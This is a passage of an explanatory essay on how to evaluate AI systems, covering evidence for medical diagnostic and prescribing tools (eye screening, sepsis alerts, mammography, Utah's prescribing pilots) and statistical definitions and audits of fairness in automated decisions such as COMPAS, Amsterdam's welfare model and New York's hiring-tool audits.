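In October 2026 Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, 2026). The comparison took place in a simulation (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, 2026). This is a good reason to test the system further, but it does not show that it is safe for patients. A clinic also needs to know how well the system performs with ordinary patients and poor records, and what its staff will do with the system's answers.

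One advantage medicine has over driving is that researchers can often randomly assign patients to care with or without a new system before most hospitals adopt it.

### Five kinds of evidence

Medical evidence forms a rough ladder, and each step brings in more of the real clinic.

| Evidence | What researchers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stored cases | Run the system on old scans or records with known answers | Blurred images, unusual patients and anything else the collection lacks |
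| Comparison with clinicians | Give doctors and the system the same cases | What doctors do outside the test, such as examining the patient or asking a colleague |
| External validation | Run the system at hospitals that played no part in its development | Whether staff act on the output, and whether patients benefit |
| Randomised trial | Assign patients by chance to care with or without the system | Rare harms, later effects, other hospitals and newer versions |
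| Monitoring in use | Track results after release | Disease in patients whom the system wrongly cleared and nobody examined again |

Most of these studies report sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. A doctor cannot work out from these two figures alone how likely a flagged patient is to be ill, because that also depends on how common the disease is.

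The next table applies the 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity found in an eye-screening trial to two groups of 1,000 people.

| | 24 percent have the disease | 2 percent have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 240 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 209 | 17 |
| Missed | 31 | 3 |
| False alarms | 71 | 91 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 75 percent | 16 percent |

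The same system goes from one false alarm for every three correct alarms to more than five for every correct one. The same software could therefore produce a much higher share of false alarms in a general screening programme than in a specialist clinic.

### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get eye exams as often as they should. A system called IDx-DR analyzes photographs of the retina taken in a primary care office and gives a result without a doctor looking at them.

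Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The developers froze the software beforehand, and the sites' own staff took the pictures after four hours of training. To establish the ground truth, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic photographs and retinal scans of the same patients, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images.

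Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system flagged 173 of them. The system exceeded the trial's goals of 85 percent sensitivity and 82.5 percent specificity, but the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so its true sensitivity could be below the goal. It flagged everyone with the most severe forms of the disease.

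A nearly identical system had scored 97 percent sensitivity in the laboratory. Part of the drop probably came from stricter grading in the trial. In the laboratory study, experts had graded the same flat photographs that the system was given, so disease that was not visible in them could not count as a miss. The trial's graders had better pictures of more of the retina. Images from real clinics were also worse, and the patients were less carefully selected.

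Seventy-three patients who completed the trial are missing from the main figures, because the system rejected their photographs or the reading centre had no complete grading for them. Nearly half of them had cloudy lenses or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of the patients in the main figures. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the system had been wrong about all 40 patients without a complete grading, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent.

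The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, by the manufacturer's count, and that the manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the system's results. In a later randomised trial summarised in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, an autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100 percent. Higher completion may matter more than a few points of accuracy, because specialists cannot detect disease in patients who never make an appointment.

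None of these later figures measures how often the system misses disease in routine use. Clinics can count false alarms because flagged patients see a specialist, but patients with a clear result go home. At the trial's rates, about 4 percent of the people the system clears have the disease. Specialists could check this rate by examining a random sample of a few hundred cleared patients every year.

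### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 percent increase in mortality, so an early warning could save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers reported that it performed much worse than Epic's own figures had indicated.

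Such studies often use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of Epic's first model found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, possibly because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so some of the model's warnings may have told staff what they already knew.

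Epic released a new model in 2022 that each hospital can adjust to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model at the same sites. This time the results were fairly consistent with the developer's figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

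Most of the alarms were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. The hospital with the most accurate results did not have the highest share of correct alarms. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, specificity was 96 percent and 20 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, specificity was 88 percent, but 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis because the disease was more than three times as common there.

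The burden also depends on how researchers count alerts. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. When Wong and colleagues counted each alert separately and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, they found that staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find a correct one. Hospitals can reduce this burden by silencing repeat alerts for several hours.

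The 60 percent figure excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases, so the model gave a useful warning in only about 42 percent of the total. Doctors may recognise many of these early cases without help, but a hospital should not expect the alarm to catch them.

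When the model correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, depending on which of the four systems was using it. It would take a randomised trial to show whether staff used that time to save lives. Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model.

### The Swedish mammography trial

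In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI support. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial does not show what would happen if the AI worked alone.

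The most important outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at the screening, and others grew quickly afterward. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

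There were fewer interval cancers with AI support, which Lund University presents as fewer missed cancers, but chance could easily explain the difference. The 95 percent interval runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and it narrowly did. This is good evidence that hospitals can adopt AI support without making screening much worse, which matters because radiologists are scarce and the AI reduced their reading work by 44 percent.

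Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. Even at that specificity, about 15 in every 1,000 healthy women get a false alarm, more than twice the number whose screening finds a cancer.

The higher sensitivity is hard to interpret because sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening as a success, whether or not finding it helped the woman. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 75 more cancers found at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have appeared later, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case her treatment was unnecessary.

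The panel believes the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is plausible, but two years of follow-up is too short to tell. If the AI mainly finds dangerous cancers earlier, later screening rounds should find fewer of them in the AI group.

### Better than which doctors, and by whose answers?

In a study that compares a system with doctors, someone has to decide the right answers, and that person is often another doctor. Suppose an expert panel is wrong about five cases in 100. A perfect system would score 95 percent against the panel's answers, while a system that had learned to make the same five mistakes could score 100 percent.

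Specialist graders sometimes miss disease. In the eye trial, retinal scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients, but the reading centre had identified it in only six of them from photographs. The sepsis study could also miss cases, because it counted an infection as suspected only if a doctor had ordered a laboratory culture and antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody suspected would not count as a sepsis case. Adding more expert opinions can reduce random errors in the ground truth, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share.

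Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases by the same grading standard, well below IDx-DR's 87 percent. But those doctors saw different patients and examined their eyes directly instead of reading photographs. An eye doctor can also notice other diseases, so a system can beat specialists at the task in a study and still be a poor replacement for an appointment. In the trial, 11 patients had a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR, which looks only for diabetic damage, did not refer six of them.

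Test conditions can also handicap the doctors. A general physician who meets a baffling case in practice can look it up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. If a study doesn't allow this, it measures what the doctor remembers rather than the care the patient would get.

For most systems, the useful comparison is between clinicians with the AI and clinicians without it. In a trial in Kenya, 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, treated 9,691 patients with or without advice from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers found no sign that the advice caused harm, but any benefit was probably modest. Patients who consult AI themselves may not gain much either. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better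 than other methods* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people who asked AI about medical symptoms made no better decisions than those who used other methods, such as an internet search.

Staff may also stop using a system, and an accuracy score cannot predict whether they will. *China Just Let AI Run an Eye Clinic. Here's What Happened* (Nield, 2026) describes a Chinese eye clinic designed around AI. Five months after it opened, staff used the AI in only 41 of that month's 1,113 examinations. After the developers made it faster and reduced the number of clicks, use rose to 259 of 1,126.

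### Diagnosing and prescribing without a clinician

Developers are now testing systems that do more of the doctor's job. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE chatbot asked 100 patients about their symptoms before urgent appointments at a Boston primary care clinic and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk.

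None of the supervising physicians had to stop any of the 100 chats, but by the zero-failure formula, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3 percent. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the supervisors noted one made-up statement and corrected or added to as many as six chats. The study also excluded pregnant patients, emergencies and mental health complaints, so the result does not cover some of the riskiest conversations.

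AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 percent of cases. Reviewers who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', though the doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective. But the doctors received AMIE's list before they saw the patients. They may have adopted some of its ideas, which may also have influenced the final diagnoses that the researchers took from the patients' charts.

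#### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing whether AI can prescribe. State and federal laws do not allow AI to prescribe, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The first pilot, by the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions that a doctor has written. In the first phase, a doctor must approve every renewal.

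TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results for the first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 720 and referred the other 280 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. For the rest, about 65 per 1,000 requests, they wanted more information first, such as a lab result. They also thought 31 percent of the referrals were unnecessary, which is a safer mistake.

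After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement as "minor-to-moderate" at worst, while outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the AI's work, but the state has started an independent evaluation.

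In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a doctor has to check for side effects and new drug interactions. The state replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. That addresses the concern for the first phase but not for the next, in which renewals can go straight to a pharmacist.

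In October 2026, Utah went further and approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The pilot was one of three new ones that could eventually provide care plans or medicines without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

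The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how Nolla can move to less review by doctors. At first, two doctors must approve every prescription. If they agree with the AI at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases, and it never fails to stop when a rule requires it, doctors may instead review prescriptions weekly, after they are issued. Later, they may check only a monthly sample of at least 10 percent. The AI can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, and a severe adverse event returns every case to human review.

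This is a sensible way to release such a system, but the samples are small. A separate pilot for psychiatric medicines requires more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously harmful, there would be a 78 percent chance that a sample of 250 contained none. Doctronic's agreement originally let the company apply for the next phase after 250 renewals in total. Utah has usefully changed this to require 250 in each group of medicines, so the company cannot use a good record with one group to advance a riskier one.

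Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure of safety. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the AI's judgement is within the normal range, but doctors who often disagree with each other are too imprecise a standard to reveal rare errors. Utah would learn more by tracking the patients' side effects and hospital admissions and comparing them with those of similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions.

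### Changing a device after approval

The FDA normally reviews a significant change to a medical device before the company can sell the new version. This is slow for AI, which developers may want to retrain often. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, assesses their risks, and specifies how it will test each change and what results the change must achieve. The company can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

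A plan for updating an eye-screening system might allow retraining on more photographs from the same camera if the new version still meets the original goals for sensitivity and specificity. Detecting a different disease would need a new regulatory application. A new camera can also call for new clinical evidence. IDx-DR's maker paired a revised system with a handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two and produces images with less contrast. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new study the company paid for, which took place at eight primary care sites and was designed with advice from the FDA.

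These plans spare regulators from reviewing every update, but they make the choice of test very important. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography program, apparently the one used in MASAI. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which screening misses, the share went from 45.0 to 44.5 percent. A test that used only cancers found at screening would have shown a clear improvement, even though the program had become no better at flagging interval cancers.

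## How could anyone show that an automated decision system is fair?

Unfair decisions are harder to detect than car crashes. If a welfare agency's software flags a woman for investigation, she may know that she has done nothing wrong, but she cannot tell whether the software treated her unfairly, because every such system flags some honest people. An auditor trying to find out whether it flags honest migrants more often than honest citizens has to compare thousands of decisions and know which applicants were migrants and which were honest. An appeal might correct the woman's case without revealing such a pattern.

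Even with perfect records, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions, because there are several reasonable definitions of fairness and they conflict.

### Three definitions

Suppose an agency's software flags benefit applications that may contain serious errors, and every applicant belongs to group A or group B. The agency could ask for any of the following.

- **Equal predictive value.** Of the applications the software flags, the same share in each group really contain an error, so a flag means the same thing whoever receives it. Calibration applies this idea to each score separately. Applicants who score 7 out of 10, for example, turn out to have errors equally often in both groups.
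- **Equal false-positive rates.** Of the applications without errors, the software wrongly flags the same share in each group.
- **Equal false-negative rates.** Of the applications with errors, the software misses the same share in each group.

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that no imperfect system can meet all three if errors are more common in one group than in the other.

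1. Let p be the share of a group's applications that contain errors, known as the base rate, and let FNR be the false-negative rate. The software correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group's applications.
2. Let PPV be the predictive value. For every correct flag, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a predictive value of 70 percent, this is 30/70, or about 0.43.
3. Multiplying these two results gives the wrong flags as a share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of applications without errors, gives the false-positive rate:

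FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same predictive value and false-negative rate but different values of p, their false-positive rates must differ. The table shows this for 1,000 applicants in each group, with a predictive value of 70 percent and a false-negative rate of 40 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 500 | 200 |
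| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 129 | 51 |
| Applications without errors | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 26 percent | 6 percent |

An honest applicant in group A is four times as likely to face an investigation as an honest applicant in group B. The agency could lower that rate to 6 percent for group A and keep the predictive value at 70 percent, but the software would then miss 85 percent of the errors in group A, compared with 40 percent in group B.

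Better software reduces the conflict, and a perfect predictor would remove it because it would make no wrong flags. The formula does not depend on how decisions are made, so it applies to human caseworkers too. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a related proof about scores. As Chouldechova summarises it, a calibrated score cannot also give both groups the same average score among people who reoffend and the same average among people who do not.

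### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial product that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, and its developer, Northpointe, disagreed.

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked public records to see who was arrested again within two years. It treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. The figures below come from its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

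| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51 percent | 39 percent |
| False-positive rate | 45 percent | 23 percent |
| False-negative rate | 28 percent | 48 percent |
| Predictive value | 63 percent | 59 percent |

ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled higher-risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than black ones to be labelled low-risk. ProPublica also found that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar criminal histories, ages and later behaviour.

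Northpointe relied on the last row. A higher-risk label was about equally accurate for both races, so a judge could interpret it the same way for every defendant. Adjusting the scores to equalise the false-positive rates would make the same label mean a greater risk for one race than for the other.

Chouldechova's formula shows that most of the gap in false-positive rates follows from the base rates. If both groups had the predictive value and false-negative rate that ProPublica found for all defendants combined, the false-positive rates would still be about 42 percent for black defendants and 26 percent for white ones. Some critics thought ProPublica should have used a higher cut-off score, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance at a higher cut-off too.

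ProPublica's data also contained a mistake that, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake affects the predictive values but has little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Each side was therefore mostly right about its own measure. Which measure matters more depends on what happens to the people flagged. If a high score keeps someone in jail, the false-positive rate seems more important, because it measures how often the system flags people who would have stayed out of trouble. If a high score brings extra support, a false positive does much less harm.

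The base rates are also open to doubt, because they count arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference between 51 and 39 percent reflects policing. A score could then have equal predictive value for both groups partly because it correctly predicts unequal treatment by the police.

### Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done

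A court can find out whether a released defendant returned for trial, but not whether a jailed one would have. Employers have the same problem with applicants they reject, as do welfare agencies with applications they never investigate. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls it pervasive wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out.

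The gaps can cause errors in software as well as in audits. Suppose judges release young defendants only if a parent comes to court, and nobody records this. The young people in the data will mostly have behaved well, so software trained on the data may rate young defendants as low-risk, including those with no parent to help them. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, such software predicts outcomes only for the kind of people earlier decision-makers selected.

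Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial solution by using the fact that some judges in New York City release more defendants than others. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants, and the lenient judge releases 90 while the strict judge releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour is on record, and count as jailed the ten the software rates riskiest. This leaves 80 people, the same number the strict judge released, so the researchers can compare the two groups. If fewer of the software's 80 missed their court dates, its selection was better than the strict judge's.

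In simulations, software could cut crime by up to about 25 percent without increasing the number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by about 42 percent without increasing crime. In the New York data, "crime" meant failing to appear in court. The researchers found similar results in national data and concluded that judges often treat noise as meaningful.

This comparison, known as contraction, assumes that the two judges see similar defendants, which is reasonable if courts assign cases more or less at random. It also assumes that lenient judges are about as good as strict ones at using information that is missing from the records. In this comparison, the software can only jail people whom a judge released. To calculate the effect of releasing people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. The 42 percent figure is therefore based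 on weaker evidence than a direct comparison of released defendants.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and proposes a more formal way to use the differences between decision-makers. It also describes a method that assumes a bad outcome whenever several officials consistently reject the same kind of case. If the officials share a prejudice, this method would treat it as fact. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

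Missing outcomes also make it harder to measure discrimination, since an auditor cannot calculate a false-positive rate without knowing which jailed defendants would have behaved well. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, developed statistical methods for estimating discrimination in bail decisions.

The simulations also replaced judges with software, whereas in practice judges usually receive its advice and make the decision themselves. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50 percent in borderline cases, perhaps because judges could point to the recommendation if a defendant they released later committed a violent crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova,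 Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of judges in the courts it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' view that the software predicts better than most judges, but it also means that a court that lets judges overrule the software should expect smaller gains than the simulations suggest.

A welfare agency can get better evidence than a court, because it can fully investigate a random sample of applications, whatever their scores. This would put some honest people through an investigation, but even a modest sample would show how often the software misses errors and whether it misses more in some groups.

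### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

In 2019, officials in Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications the city should investigate. They hoped to investigate fewer people and find a higher share of applications with errors. They also wanted to avoid repeating the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model's results.

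The city took more care than most. It chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, and left out gender, nationality, age and postal code. It consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables but then called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

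The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city admitted that the label was partly subjective, so any prejudice among past investigators could have affected the labels the model learned from.

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of fairness for the first version of the model.

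| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 percent | 53 percent |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 14 percent | 18 percent |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 26 percent | 44 percent |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 40 percent | 33 percent |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but it was unfair to Dutch applicants by the fourth, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

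The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That aim is sensible, but the measure is a poor guide to the risk an honest person faces. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of the Dutch applicants needed investigating. If the city had wrongly flagged 14 percent of all applicants in each group, a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would still have had a 35 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for a Dutch applicant.

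To correct the imbalance, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to others, and they did the opposite among the remaining cases. This nearly eliminated the gap on the city's chosen measure, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, whom the city had not included in its own bias tests.

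The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the first model had wrongly flagged more men and non-Dutch applicants. Before the live pilot, the city stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the public Dutch Algorithm Register, that the model treated people more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

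#### The live pilot

For a few months in 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias came back in the other direction, with the model 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, but was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating.

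Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for a flag was too low, because errors were much more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold, but this might not have removed the new bias.

The project's manager wanted another year to improve the model, but the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023. The official later explained that a system with such a large bias would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

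Dropping Smart Check was reasonable, since it had failed at both of its aims. But the city had required evidence that the model was fair, and it did not require the same of the process the model was meant to replace. It went back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

### How many applications does an audit need?

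The 22 percent gap between women and men might partly reflect chance. Suppose a model really does wrongly flag 10 percent of men and 12.2 percent of women, which is 22 percent more. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, an auditor needs the following number of people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.122 × 0.878) / (0.122 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,200

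This comes to 6,400 applications, four times as many as in Amsterdam's pilot. With 800 men and 800 women, the auditor would have less than a one in three chance of detecting the gap. A pilot of that size could reliably detect a gap only if the model wrongly flagged women nearly 50% more often than men.

Checking for unfairness to smaller groups takes far more data. If a minority makes up 5 percent of applicants, the auditor needs about 1,800 people from that minority to detect the same gap, which means about 36,000 applications in total. Checking combinations of characteristics, such as migrant women with children, takes even more data. An auditor who finds no significant difference in a small sample has therefore not shown that a system is fair. The auditor should report the largest gap consistent with the data, just as a tester who sees no failures reports an upper limit on the failure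 rate.

But checking many groups can make a fair system look unfair by chance. If a perfectly fair system undergoes 20 independent comparisons at the 5 percent significance level, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will show a significant difference.

### Do compulsory bias audits work?

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects from each group, by race and sex, and divides it by the highest group's share to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law does not require any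 particular ratio.

These ratios compare selection rates, not error rates. They show whether a tool selects women at a lower rate than men, but not whether it rejects women who would have done the job well more often than it rejects such men. Employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, which is the missing-outcomes problem again.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits and found 116. These came from only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants. A missing audit does not prove that a company broke the law. As *Null Compliance* (2024) pointed out, employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

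Many existing audits reveal little. Some used artificial test data, and in at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. An employer can also rely on an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data. This avoids publishing ratios based on a handful of people, but it means that audits often don't check how Native Americans and Pacific Islanders fare.

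Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83 percent of the audits. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants known to be black and half of the white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were black and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption about the missing data is extreme. If the people with missing data had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest, the figure would be 28 percent.

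Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff tested the city's telephone hotline, 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right agency.

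The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it declined to search proactively for violations or to find out why so few people complain. Their employer, DCI Consulting Group, carries out these audits. Rejected applicants rarely know how a tool treated anyone else, so enforcement that relies on complaints is unlikely to uncover much discrimination.

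New York's rules are narrow, and nobody has measured whether they made hiring fairer, so none of this shows that audits cannot work. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports a broader audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, by an author whose organisation specialises in such audits. The audit covered about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022 and the whole process from an employer's request to the shortlist. Overall, men and women had practically the same results. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's impact ratio was 0.786, and for women aged 46 to 55 it was 0.77. People aged 55 and over did not appear in the records, although they made up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce. The ratio for non-binary candidates was 0.295, but this was based on only 285 records.

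An audit that covered only the software might have missed these patterns, because staff choose the search terms and decide who goes on the shortlist. Even this audit could not establish what caused the patterns. The data did not include candidates' qualifications or experience, so some of the gaps could reflect differences between applicants. The software's supplier keeps its matching method secret, and the agency does not record which candidates a search leaves out.

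## Can the argument be made for general-purpose models that outperform their examiners?

A driverless car has one job, and people can usually tell afterwards whether it did that job safely. A general-purpose model, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, may lack both advantages. Customers decide what to use it for, often after it has gone on sale. On some tasks it also outperforms the people who would mark its work, which can leave them without a test oracle, a way to tell whether its output is correct.

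### A system with no operating domain

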